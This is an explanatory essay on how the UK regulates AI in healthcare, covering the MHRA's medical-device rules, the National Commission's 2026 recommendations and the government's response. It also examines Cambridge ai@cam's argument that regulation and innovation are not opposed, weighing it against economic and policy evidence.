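# Regulation and innovation in UK healthcare AI: the Cambridge argument about the National Commission

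## The Commission, its report and the Cambridge response

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare is an advisory body that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, set up in September 2025. Its members reviewed the rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in health care and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, all of which the government accepted on 6 October. On the day the recommendations came out, ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, posted a short commentary, *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which treats regulating AI and innovating with it as a false choice.

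The National Health Service (NHS) already uses AI, under rules that predate the technology. When the government announced the Commission in *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, it reported that every stroke unit in England was using AI to help interpret brain scans. Half of hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, were deploying it to help diagnose conditions such as lung cancer.

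### How software becomes a medical device

The MHRA is an executive agency of the Department of Health and Social Care. Its job is to make sure that medicines and devices work and are "acceptably safe", meaning that their benefits justify their risks. For a medicine, the agency's assessors decide whether to grant a licence. For a device, the manufacturer has to show that the product meets the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and an outside organisation checks the riskier products. The MHRA keeps the register of devices and acts when something goes wrong.

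This system covers software if the manufacturer offers it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring a disease. The instructions for use, labelling and promotional material are evidence of that intended purpose, as the law firm Bristows explains in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*. AI has no separate regime. The MHRA treats it as a subset of software, and medical software as one kind of device, according to its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*.

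Whether device law applies to an AI note-taker depends on what its maker claims it does, which may be much less than it can do. These tools, which the MHRA calls ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and write it up. The MHRA's guidance *Ambient voice technology enabled products* separates those covered by device law from those outside it. A product that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review falls outside device law, according to *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, published by the health technology news site HTN. If the maker advertised the same software as a way of suggesting diagnoses, it would have a medical purpose and device law would apply. The MHRA advises users of unregulated tools to consider carefully what information and practices they need for safe deployment,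 which leaves hospitals with work that a regulator would otherwise share.

Nobody can test whether a product works until its intended purpose is settled. The MHRA warned in *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023) that a vague purpose undermines the clinical evidence, the manufacturer's quality management and later monitoring.

Once a product qualifies as a device, the next matter is its risk class. General devices run from Class I, the lowest, through Classes IIa and IIb to Class III. For most Class I products the manufacturer does the whole job itself. The steps, which the MHRA lists in its *Guidance on Class I medical devices*, are to:

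- confirm that the product belongs in Class I;
- check it against the essential requirements of the regulations;
- carry out a clinical evaluation and prepare the technical documentation;
- draw up a declaration of conformity and apply the UKCA mark, the British sign that a product meets the rules.

The manufacturer must also register the device with the MHRA, as it must for every class. Outside reviewers assess a Class I product only if it is sterile or has a measuring function, and the MHRA's chart of assessment routes limits their review to those aspects. No one outside the company has to examine the evidence for an ordinary Class I app before it goes on sale. "Self-declared Class I" means that the company must still meet the legal requirements but assesses its own compliance.

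Devices in higher classes need an assessment by an approved body, an organisation that the MHRA designates. If the product passes, the approved body issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can mark the device, register it and sell it in England, Wales and Scotland. Products with the European CE mark can also stay on the market until at least 2028, according to the NHS guide *Regulation*. Northern Ireland follows European Union device law, so a reform of "UK" regulation may in practice apply only to Great Britain.

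Duties continue after a device is sold, through post-market surveillance, which means collecting evidence about the device in use and acting on it. Manufacturers report adverse events to the MHRA and carry out field safety corrective actions, such as recalls or warnings to users. Patients and staff can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. This part of the law was already changing before the Commission met. In 2025 the law firm Taylor Wessing noted, in *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, that new surveillance regulations had become law but the rest of a planned reform had yet to appear. In the meantime, the MHRA had been publishing principles and guidance.

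### Why the system fits AI badly

This system relies mainly on a single assessment before sale. That suits a product like a hip implant, where each copy should match the one the assessors examined. According to HTN, the Commission complains that the rules were mostly written for such products, which change little and which an assessor can judge reliably in one assessment.

An AI product may stop performing as it did when it was assessed, even if its code stays the same, because its results depend on the data it receives, the patients it is used for and how staff use it. All of these vary between hospitals and over time. Haris Shuaib, who runs Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said in the MHRA's press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest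 in saying this, but he is also one of the few people who see the problem daily.

Developers also change the code, and they often should, because a model needs regular updates to stay safe and effective. The Commission found that the present framework makes updating hard. It expects this to get harder as it becomes less practical for assessors to identify and check every future change before a product goes on sale. A company that needs a new assessment for each update has a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, made a related point to a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026. He said AI will change four assumptions behind the way his agency and others regulate. The first is that a product takes many years to develop, as medicines do.

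While these complaints are about slow or rigid rules, the Commission complained that the rules for the lowest-risk products are too lax. It concluded that there is limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients of many AI products because they are self-declared as Class I. Some may need more than self-registration before use.

The evidence that the MHRA published in the summer of 2026 tends to support the same view. The charity Patient Safety Learning summarised its first finding as a clear call for proportionate regulation that covers a product's whole life. HTN reports that 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, 61 per cent thought the requirements for clinical evidence insufficient, and 65 per cent wanted more done on post-market surveillance. Respondents are likely to be people with a grievance,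 so the figures are a poor guide to how common these views are, but they show that the complaint was mostly that the rules require too little. Loosening the rules generally would not address that complaint, though a general tightening would make the updating problem worse.

### What the Commission was asked to do

In September 2025, ministers presented the Commission as a way to speed things up. It would advise the MHRA on rewriting the "regulatory rulebook" for AI in healthcare, with publication in 2026, and would immediately look at tools "held back by regulatory uncertainty", including note-takers for doctors. The government said clearer rules would also attract technology companies to invest in the UK. The commissioners were more cautious. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* of their first meeting, on 15 October 2025, record the ambition to make Great Britain "the fastest and safest place" to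 regulate medical AI, and also the view that patient safety is paramount.

The Commission is non-statutory (no Act of Parliament created it), and its advice is not binding. The MHRA hosts it and supplies its secretariat. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye specialist and professor of regulatory science at the University of Birmingham. The deputy chair is Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. There are ten other founding members. According to the MHRA's page on the Commission, they include a lawyer who writes on the future of the professions, two American health-AI leaders, the head of the Health Foundation (a health charity and think tank) and the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence.

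Four working groups fed the commissioners with advice. The MHRA's membership list of March 2026 shows how different they were:

| Working group | Chair | Who sat on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross Whitehall | Lawrence Tallon, MHRA | Government departments, NHS England, other regulators, Number 10 |
| Devolved Authorities | Cathie Sudlow, University of Edinburgh | Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments, health bodies and universities |
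| Health Systems | Henrietta Hughes | Hospitals, medical royal colleges, patient groups, universities, think tanks |
| Technology | Neil Lawrence, University of Cambridge | 31 organisations, mostly companies, among them Google, Apple, Anthropic, Palantir and Philips |

The commissioners planned to meet monthly until May 2026 and to publish by the summer. Over the year they gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people through a call for evidence, polling by Ipsos, and discussions with professionals and industry. The Health Foundation, their research partner, also ran workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Unlike a poll, which measures how widespread an opinion is, a small group that meets over several sessions can show what people think once they have learned something about the subject.

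### The report

The Commission's report, which the MHRA published as *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), has three chapters. In their foreword, Denniston and Hughes write that the debate they heard was about how to use AI in healthcare, not whether to use it. Their remit went well beyond devices. According to the MHRA, it included accountability, clinical practice and the governance of healthcare organisations, which explains why so much of the report concerns bodies that the agency does not regulate.

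The first chapter, on proportionate lifecycle regulation, covers the device rules. "Proportionate" means that the burden should match the risk, and "lifecycle" means that oversight should last as long as the product is in use. The commissioners want a clearer definition of a medical device, so that developers know whether their software qualifies, and a classification system that addresses the known weaknesses of self-declared Class I without burdening truly low-risk products. They want the MHRA to be able to authorise some product changes in advance and to allow limited, supervised use of promising tools before full authorisation. In exchange, manufacturers would report more often on how their products perform, and those that break the law could face fines. The chapter also treats health equity as part of safety, so a tool that works well on average but badly for one group of patients has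 a safety problem.

The second chapter is about system-wide responsibility. The commissioners suggest that frontline staff currently risk carrying "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". They propose a shared-responsibility model that gives manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would record who controls which risk. Health departments would develop tools for hospitals to judge their own AI readiness, meaning their ability to choose, introduce, monitor and stop AI products safely, and hospitals would share what they learn. The Department of Health and Social Care would also bring together health bodies from the four nations to make sure patients have a route to redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

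The third chapter covers trust, transparency and predictability. The commissioners say patients should be able to learn when AI plays a part in their care, and anyone should be able to look up safety information about a particular product, including adverse incidents. They also ask for better design and clearer information for clinicians, so that the people who use a device understand it. Predictability is mainly for developers, who want to talk to regulators early and know what evidence they will be expected to provide. It sits a little oddly beside public trust, since patients can distrust a regulator that companies find predictable, and the two groups may want different things from the same rule.

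### The government's answer

The government replied within four weeks. The 42-page *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) accepts all 44 recommendations and gives first steps for each. The speed is less surprising given that officials from the health and science departments, NHS England and Number 10 had sat on the Cross Whitehall group while the Commission was at work.

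The commitments vary in firmness. The MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers may change AI devices as they adapt and improve. In 2027 it will begin consulting on how to decide which AI products are devices and which class they belong in (Patient Safety Learning, *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission*, 2026). This was the Commission's first recommendation. The government has committed only to exploring options for early supervised use, a leading proposal in the September press release. A roadmap with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027. The only measure to start the same day was the third phase of AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for testing products and rules with developers, which opened for applications.

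*UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Hughes welcomed the response and singled out the monitoring of AI in use, patient involvement and routes to redress. When Healthcare Today returned to the story on 28 October, in *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), the draft guidance and the roadmap were both still to come. Denniston told the magazine that he was "delighted" and called the new phase of AI Airlock an early sign of a shift in practice. He may be right, but at that point the government had agreed to a direction and a timetable. The rulebook that ministers had promised for 2026 had become a set of recommendations, and the plan for carrying them out was due in 2027.

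### ai@cam and its part in the story

ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that published the commentary, dates from 2022, when it described itself as a "flagship mission" of the university (ai@cam, 2022). It brings AI researchers together with people in other disciplines, public services and industry. Its stated aim is "a new wave of AI innovation that serves science, citizens, and society", so it is unlikely to oppose the technology itself. Jessica Montgomery is its director, and Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, is its chair.

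The two had already argued in an April 2025 opinion piece, *Universities play a vital role in the future of AI*, that public bodies should develop AI with frontline staff. They began with two British failures, the Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of branch managers, and Lorenzo, a troubled system for NHS patient records. In both cases, they argued, the designers knew too little about the system's users, the organisations had no good way to hear about problems, and managers imposed the technology without room for local variation. As an example of the approach they recommended, they described Cambridgeshire planners working with researchers on a tool to analyse responses to public consultations, which could cut the staff time required from over a year to two months. The September 2026 commentary is similarly concerned with what happens on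 the ward after the rules are in place.

The commentary, hereafter the Cambridge reflections, appeared without a named author. The reflections represent ai@cam's views and should not be attributed to Lawrence. But Lawrence, who chairs ai@cam, was a member of the Commission and chaired its Technology Working Group. In the MHRA's press release of the same day, he made the same argument as the reflections, that regulators cannot rely on a single point of approval. The programme's praise for the report is therefore not independent, and the argument has to be judged on the reasons given for it.

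## What the Cambridge argument claims

The commentary from ai@cam is fewer than 700 words long and opens with its conclusion. ai@cam writes that AI policy "too often drifts into a false dichotomy" in which we can either regulate AI or innovate with it. It argues that, more often, "the opposite holds", and that without trustworthy institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI, "much of the innovation we hope for cannot happen". It gives its reasons later, among remarks about patients, wards and clinical judgement.

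### The argument in steps

In logical order, and with two steps that ai@cam leaves unstated, the argument runs like this:

1. The innovation worth having in health care is AI that people want and can trust.
2. People gain confidence in AI when they meet systems that improve their care and are demonstrably safe and effective. They also need safeguards they understand, a route to redress and someone to hold to account. Publicity campaigns do not produce this confidence.
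3. Safety depends partly on the organisation. A model that passed its tests may still be unsafe in a particular place, in the hands of particular staff, for a particular purpose.
4. AI can weaken the judgement of the people who supervise it, so organisations have to protect that judgement and leave somebody with real authority.
5. National rules can require transparency or assign responsibility, but daily practice on the wards also shapes how AI works there. Good practice takes local knowledge, technical skill and careful governance.
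6. (Unstated) AI that people distrust, or that organisations cannot use safely, will not spread far or last.
7. (Unstated) Only trustworthy institutions can provide the evidence, safeguards, redress and local skill that the argument calls for.
8. Therefore, without trustworthy institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI, much of the innovation we hope for cannot happen.
9. Therefore regulation and innovation are not alternatives.

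The argument depends mostly on steps it leaves unstated. ai@cam writes that confidence "can be fostered if" people encounter good systems with proper safeguards. That describes one way to earn trust and rules out another, publicity, but it does not show that there are no others. A patient might trust a tool because her own doctor likes it, or because it was right last time, without knowing whether any institution had checked it.

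ai@cam warns that a person may remain nominally responsible for decisions that an AI system has in practice already made, and calls the accumulated result "agentic debt". This is a reason to want good institutions, but it doesn't obviously show that innovation will fail without them. A hospital could adopt AI quickly and count the project a success for years while its doctors' judgement declined. The warning supports the conclusion only if "innovation" is defined as innovation that leaves clinicians in charge.

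For evidence, ai@cam draws on its own experience. Participants in its public dialogues consistently say they want AI to support healthcare workers while people keep control of decisions, and from a technical perspective it has repeatedly seen AI undermine human judgement. It gives no figures or cases, which is normal for a short post on the day of a big report, but most of the support for the argument therefore has to come from elsewhere.

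### Three claims of different strength

Three claims run together in the post:

- Compatibility: a health service can regulate AI and still innovate with it.
- Benefit: good regulation leads to more useful innovation than there would otherwise be.
- Precondition: much innovation cannot happen at all without trustworthy institutions.

In Great Britain, a medical device needs a UKCA or CE mark before it can be put on the market. But the mark alone is far from enough to help patients, because a hospital still has to want the device, pay for it and make it work.

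The precondition claim is the strongest of the three. If it is true, and money, data and technology are available, then building the institutions will allow innovation that would otherwise have failed, so the benefit claim is also true. If regulation can benefit innovation, the two are compatible. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones. For example, someone can accept that the NHS can have both rules and new tools but still think the rules slow the tools down.

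The claims also need different evidence. One regulated field where useful products keep appearing is enough to establish compatibility. Stroke care is such a field, since device law covers the software that helps to interpret brain scans, and every stroke unit in England uses such software. The benefit claim needs a comparison with what would have happened under weaker or worse regulation, which nobody can observe directly. To support the precondition claim, researchers would have to study places without the institutions and show both that innovation fails there and that nothing else could have done the institutions' work.

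Economists have done a similar exercise with environmental rules. In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that tough environmental standards can support innovation. Academics then split the idea into three versions, which Meyers and de Streel (2026) set out in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, written for the think tank CERRE. In the narrow version, rules only steer innovation in a certain direction. In the weak version, they trigger some innovation that would not otherwise happen. The strong version adds that rules raise the productivity of firms, and perhaps of the whole economy. Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence for the narrow and weak versions and call the strong one more controversial.

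Even the strong version of Porter's idea claims only that regulation is beneficial. But ai@cam's wording implies that innovation is impossible without regulation, which nobody in the debate over Porter's idea had to show. One of the paper's own examples illustrates the difference. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in mobile networks after the European Union mandated a single standard, GSM, which they had helped to develop. The mandate may well have helped the two companies, but mobile phones did not depend on it, since Americans got them too while several standards competed in the United States.

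Meyers and de Streel conclude that regulation can help or hinder innovation, depending on what the rules target and how officials design them. Amazon, Microsoft and several national regulators supported the work, so the paper's funders had interests on both sides.

### What a false dichotomy leaves standing

A false dichotomy presents two options as if people had to choose exactly one, when they could have both or choose something else. In a trade-off, having more of one good means having less of another. Showing that a dichotomy is false does not remove the trade-off between the two options.

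Suppose a hospital buys software to flag possible lung cancers on chest X-rays. Before relying on it, the radiologists run it in the background for a month and compare its results with their own. The hospital can both test the software and use it, so "test it or use it" is a false dichotomy. There is still a trade-off, because if the software works, some patients missed its benefit during that month, and more would have missed it during a six-month check.

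It may not hold at every point, though. If the first month exposes a fault that would have led the hospital to abandon the software, the check has helped both safety and innovation, but the fifth and sixth months may add only delay. So the useful argument is usually about how much checking to do, and when. Meyers and de Streel make the same point about regulation generally, noting that very weak rules can impose costs without changing what companies do, while very strict ones can drive companies out of the market.

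In June 2026 the Commission's leaders, Denniston and Hughes, wrote in the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) that the challenge "is not choosing between innovation and safety" but achieving both. Yet they also admitted the trade-off, observing that people's views became more nuanced once they had considered "practical trade-offs". The report summarises 761 responses from individuals and organisations.

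Denniston had been blunter in November 2025, in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*. He wrote that delay can harm patients and force the small companies that often build these tools out of business, and that a failure to innovate can endanger patients as much as a failure to regulate. On that view, a regulator who waits for more evidence is putting one group of patients at risk to protect another.

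The public also seems to see a trade-off. According to Health Tech World's *Public wants safety and human oversight at heart of AI regulation* (2026), the Health Foundation's research found that people want safety and accuracy to take priority over speed and innovation, which suggests they think these goals can conflict.

### How much the hedges concede

ai@cam qualifies its argument twice in the opening lines. "More often" makes the rejection of the dichotomy a claim about frequency, and so concedes that regulation does sometimes get in the way. It had to concede this, since the report it was praising contains an example. The difficulty of updating models under the present rules may hold back innovation that could benefit patients, as HTN reports from the Commission's findings. Whether such cases are rarer than the opposite kind is something that one would have to count, and ai@cam does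 not try.

The other hedge, "much of", means that one excellent tool that spread with no oversight would not refute the claim that innovation needs trustworthy institutions. But "much" is vague, and could mean most of the valuable uses of AI or a sizeable minority. A fair reading is a share large enough that the NHS could not meet its ambitions without it.

ai@cam does not qualify "cannot happen". A claim that innovation would be slower, more expensive or more uneven without good institutions would have been much easier to defend, and it would have been the benefit claim.

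Two other phrases could make the argument impossible to test. One is the innovation "we hope for". If a tool succeeded without good institutions, a defender could reply that nobody should have hoped for it. Some scholars make desirability part of the definition of innovation. Meyers and de Streel cite Pierre Larouche and Yingchao Yu, who keep the word for inventions that have a positive effect on society and fit fundamental rights and public policy. Under that definition, a sound rule can hardly ever block innovation, because whatever it blocked would not have qualified. The other phrase is "trustworthy institutions". If innovation failed despite them, the defender could decide that they had not been trustworthy after all. Both phrases need definitions that people can apply before they know the outcome.

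### More than the regulator

The institutions are those for "regulating, evaluating, and deploying" AI. In the NHS, the MHRA is mainly responsible for regulating products, and hospitals and other care providers for deploying them. Approved bodies, researchers and hospital staff share responsibility for evaluation.

Evidence about the MHRA alone therefore cannot settle the precondition claim. If the agency became quick, clear and widely trusted but little useful AI reached patients, the reason might be that hospitals had no staff to install it. Some tools, such as the simpler AI note-takers, are not covered by device law. If one of these spread well, hospitals might have tested and supervised it themselves, in which case some of the institutions were already in place.

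Several people close to the Commission place the main difficulty outside the regulator. In *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the press release for the report, Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, said "the real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI at the scale needed. In the Digital Health interview *Alastair Denniston* (2026), the Commission's chair described the current overlap between what the NHS needs, what the technology can do and what the system is ready for as "fairly modest", and said that much of the work of improving readiness lies with the frontline NHS. However, according to *Regulating AI in healthcare*, a BMJ Group article, it is also unclear whether regulatory capacity and infrastructure can keep pace as the NHS moves from small pilots to system-wide use.

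ai@cam seems to mean that innovation needs all three kinds of institution. It does not consider whether one could stand in for another. A teaching hospital with its own data scientists might manage safely under a weak regulator, while a small hospital might depend on the regulator almost entirely. If so, no single institution is a precondition everywhere, and the claim would have to be about combinations.

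### Does anyone think it is a choice?

ai@cam names no opponent. The nearest thing to one is Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in the United States. Adam Thierer sees innovation policy as divided by the "permission question": must inventors seek the blessing of officials before they develop and deploy something new? He describes two "conflicting attitudes" to it. The precautionary principle restricts a new technology until its developers prove that it will do no harm. Permissionless innovation allows it by default and deals with problems if they arise.

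Thierer applies this either/or framing to health. He complains that in 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and devices, ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test. He also lists advanced medical devices among the technologies at risk from precautionary thinking.

But Thierer states that permissionless innovation is "not an absolutist position". He argues that innovation should be allowed by default and that whoever wants a restriction should have to justify it with a rigorous analysis of benefits and costs. He accepts that precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Medical AI only partly fits this list. A missed cancer is tangible and may be irreversible, but it may take years to show and is not catastrophic on the scale of his examples, private ownership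 of uranium and bazookas.

When an interviewer asked him to explain the idea, he said innovation should continue unless there is a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, "such as when a new drug has dangerous side-effects" (Meyer, in *Entrepreneurs Should Be Innocent Until Proven Guilty*). But to discover those side-effects before thousands of people take the drug, someone must run trials and someone must be able to require them, so at least two of ai@cam's institutions are still needed.

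Thierer agrees that innovation needs institutions of some kind. In a shorter piece for Mercatus, he urges policymakers to promote the rule of law and courts, property rights, contracts and free trade. He would rely on the courts to compensate people after a harm, and ai@cam also wants clear routes to redress. "Regulate or innovate" is a poor description of their disagreement, which is over which institutions matter most and whether any of them should act before a product reaches the public.

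Politicians have put the opposing case more crudely. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* reports that President Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI in his first week in office. A few weeks later, Vice President Vance told the European Union that its digital rules had made it "late to the race". *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, by Rosner and Bakir, found hostility to precaution at high levels of AI policymaking in both the United States and Britain, with some people treating precaution as a form of luddism. Rosner and Bakir's own language is partisan (they see a "neoliberal and libertarian agenda" at work), but some policymakers do hold the view that ai@cam argues against.

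The view that the Cambridge argument targets is harder to find in British health care. The industry bodies that the MHRA quotes from the call for evidence object to the amount of regulation, warning of "overregulation" and asking for rules in proportion to risk. Most respondents from industry, healthcare providers and the professions wanted "significant reform" of the framework rather than a complete overhaul. Support for a complete overhaul was higher among patients and the public, of whom 35 per cent favoured it and 34 per cent favoured significant reform.

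In *Is regulating AI in the NHS the right decision?*, Joe McDonald (2026) draws on some 30 years of watching NHS technology to describe two extreme camps: enthusiasts who regard rules as an obstacle, and purists who want everything settled before anyone starts. McDonald, a former NHS psychiatrist who sits on an advisory board of the Access Group, a software supplier, belongs to neither. He thinks the NHS obviously needs regulation, and that the open question is whether a regulator can move as fast as the technology.

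The stark choice appears most clearly in headlines, including his. Another example is "AI: To Regulate, or Not to Regulate?", the full title of *AI* (2026) from KFF, an American health policy organisation. The interviewee, Joe Grogan, suggests that the biggest threat in healthcare AI may be the wrong kind of regulation, which doesn't answer the title's question. So ai@cam is right to reject the dichotomy, but few of the people it needs to persuade believe in it. Most of them think regulation has drawbacks and want to know whether the benefits outweigh them.

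### Earlier versions of the claim

People were calling the choice between regulation and innovation a false one well before September 2026, though they did not all mean the same thing. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, challenged the view that stricter digital regulation inevitably compromises innovation. Bradford wrote that the technology industry vigorously promotes this view and that American lawmakers have traditionally shared it.

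Bradford and people like Thierer agree that Europe's technology companies lag behind America's, but they disagree about why. In his interview with Meyer, Thierer valued America's billion-dollar technology companies at almost $2 trillion in 2015 and Europe's large ones at $120 billion, and said that public policy must have something to do with the difference. Bradford attributes it to more basic features of the American legal and technological system, which Europe has not managed to copy, rather than to the strictness of European digital law.

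If she is right, Europe could keep its rules and still innovate, which supports the compatibility claim. Her argument supports the other two claims much less. Even if strict rules did not hold Europe back, they may not have pushed it forward, and American companies grew enormous while digital regulation was light. Neither author was writing mainly about hospitals, where a faulty product can kill someone.

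An undated article on AI in the NHS, reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, cites the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, as saying there need not be a choice between privacy and innovation. The article combines this view with two compatible ones, warning that over-regulation would make the public sector miss opportunities and arguing that AI can succeed in the NHS only if patients and professionals have confidence in the system.

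Months before the report came out, the Commission's chair, Denniston, had gone further than saying that regulation and innovation are compatible. He told Digital Health in a February 2026 interview, "The better your brakes, the faster you can go," which implies that regulation helps innovation. This is a good argument for monitoring, since he was talking about spotting safety problems after launch and stepping in before anyone comes to harm. It works less well for approval before sale, which holds a product back until it passes review.

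On the day ai@cam published its post, the heads of two public bodies that oversee this kind of work made stronger claims than it did. In the MHRA's press release, Lawrence Tallon said that the NHS will realise the opportunities of AI "only" with a modern regulatory framework. Matt Westmore, the head of the Health Research Authority, said that innovation "can only succeed" when people develop and use it safely, responsibly and with public trust. Neither man allowed for exceptions, so ai@cam's "much of" looks careful by comparison.

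### What would count against each claim

The claim that regulation and innovation are compatible is already fairly safe. To refute it, a critic would have to show that effective rules stop innovation, and the stroke units are evidence that they don't have to.

Good institutions with no gain in innovation would count against the benefit claim. This would be the case if the MHRA issued clear rules and made timely decisions, independent teams evaluated products well and hospitals had the staff to use them, but after several years no more useful AI had reached patients than in comparable health systems with weaker institutions. The measure would have to be better care, because the number of registered products could rise without improving it. Meyers and de Streel note a similar disappointment in data protection, where Europe's law helped to protect people's rights but did not produce the thriving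 privacy-technology industry that lawmakers had wanted.

That result would not refute the precondition claim, because the institutions might be necessary while something else, such as money or usable data, is missing. Useful AI spreading well without trustworthy institutions would count against the claim. The benefits would have to be real and lasting, and the cases numerous enough to meet the claim's qualifier "much of". All three kinds of institution would have to be absent or poor, since a product can escape device law and still be used in a well-run hospital.

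The moon landing, McDonald's example of progress outside the usual rules, is evidence against the need for an outside regulator but not against the need for institutions. As he says, NASA sat outside the framework for ordinary aviation, but it was a large government agency with its own engineers and test programmes. Comparing hospitals would be a better test of the precondition claim. The claim would be wrong if hospitals that neither evaluated nor monitored their AI, under a regulator that did not check it either, went on to get the same lasting benefits for patients as hospitals that did both.

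## Innovation and what regulation costs it

Someone who complains that a rule blocks innovation may mean that it prevents invention, delays market entry or prevents better care. Invention is devising a new product or improving an old one, and economists usually measure it by counting patents. Market entry is the point at which a company may legally sell the product. Better care means that staff use the product and patients do better as a result. ai@cam mostly seems to mean better care when it writes of the innovation "we hope for", and better care is the hardest of the three to measure.

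A single rule can slow invention and market entry but speed up adoption. If the MHRA required every company selling software that reads mammograms to test it first on women from several ethnic groups, the test would delay market entry, and a few small companies might give up, so there would be less invention. Yet hospitals might adopt the software sooner and for more patients, because they would know that it worked for the women they treat. Dropping a rule can have the reverse effect. The simpler AI note-takers reach the market quickly because device law does not cover them, but each hospital must then check for itself that the product is safe.

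People who see regulation as a brake are mainly concerned with invention and market entry, and nearly all the evidence is about those two.

### Waiting for approval

The best data come from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated devices since 1976 and records when companies apply and when it decides. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. A Class III device, such as a pacemaker, normally needs clinical evidence and FDA approval. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and the maker of a Class I device generally only has to register.

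The first company to bring in a new kind of device waits longest for approval. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined 847 high-risk devices submitted between 1977 and 2007 and later approved by the FDA. The first device of its kind spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in review than the second. By contrast, the first drug for a group of diseases got through review faster than average. Stern's device results later appeared in a journal as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). She roughly estimates that the delay adds more than 7 per cent to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts this at $6.7 million, on top of an average cost of $94 million.

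Stern found that the first device in a new FDA product category waited longer for approval even when reviewers already understood the technology. For example, the FDA first approved implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. When a later model had a different design, such as two electrodes in the heart, the FDA sometimes gave it a new product category, and the first device in that category still waited longer. Once Stern had allowed for being first in a category, whether the technology was new to reviewers explained none of the remaining difference in waiting times.

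Written guidance from the FDA did seem to matter. Companies began applying in 2002 to sell drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. The FDA did not publish its criteria until 2008, after it had cleared four such stents. Stern looked at nine kinds of device for which the agency published guidance similarly late. After publication, review times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months.

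Nine is a small number, and reviewers may also have become quicker with practice. But if Stern is right, companies were losing months because the rules were unclear, and a better regulator could have saved them that time without lowering its standards. This part of her work supports ai@cam's view at least as much as it supports the critics of regulation.

Stern did not assess whether longer reviews improved safety. Her data exclude products that companies abandoned before approval and cover only high-risk devices, about 1 per cent of those the FDA regulates each year.

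Medical devices often spend longer in clinical trials than in regulatory review. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 devices that addressed an unmet medical need and were approved by the FDA between 2006 and 2013. The main clinical trial took a median of three years, and the longest took about seven. Regulation does not account for all of that time, since a careful company would want to know whether its device worked, and so would the doctors it hoped to sell to. The delay caused by regulation is therefore longer than the agency's review but shorter than the whole period from prototype to sale.

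### Why small firms feel it most

Much of the cost of approval is fixed. A company pays for the same trial, documents and advisers whether it sells a hundred devices or a hundred thousand. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies, which reported that meeting the FDA's requirements cost an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. The companies had a reason to overstate these figures, but even a fraction of either amount could put a start-up out of business.

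Stern found signs of the same thing among makers of heart devices. Companies short of money made up a 25 to 52 per cent smaller share of the first entrants to new product categories than of later entrants, depending on how she defined "short of money". A small firm that waits for another to open a category may still get its product approved, but patients then depend on larger companies for anything really new.

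Kev Coleman, who wrote guidelines on healthcare AI for the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, has applied the point to AI. In a statement carried by the trade magazine 24x7, he warned against rules that "benefit the biggest AI vendors while impeding innovative startups". The review *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* lists lack of regulatory knowledge as a barrier, especially for start-ups, which have to pay to acquire it. AI probably makes the problem worse, because a company whose model needs regular updates may have to pay again for each important change.

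### Products that nobody made

Delay and cost may also stop people from developing a product at all. The Mercatus Center's *Maze of FDA Regulations Slows Medical Innovation to a Crawl* argues that we will never know which life-saving technologies "were left on scratch pads" for this reason. That is true, and it is a weakness in how people usually judge regulators, who get blamed for bad products they allow but hardly ever for good ones that were never developed. It also makes the claim hard to check, because nobody can list the missing inventions and economists have to estimate their number indirectly.

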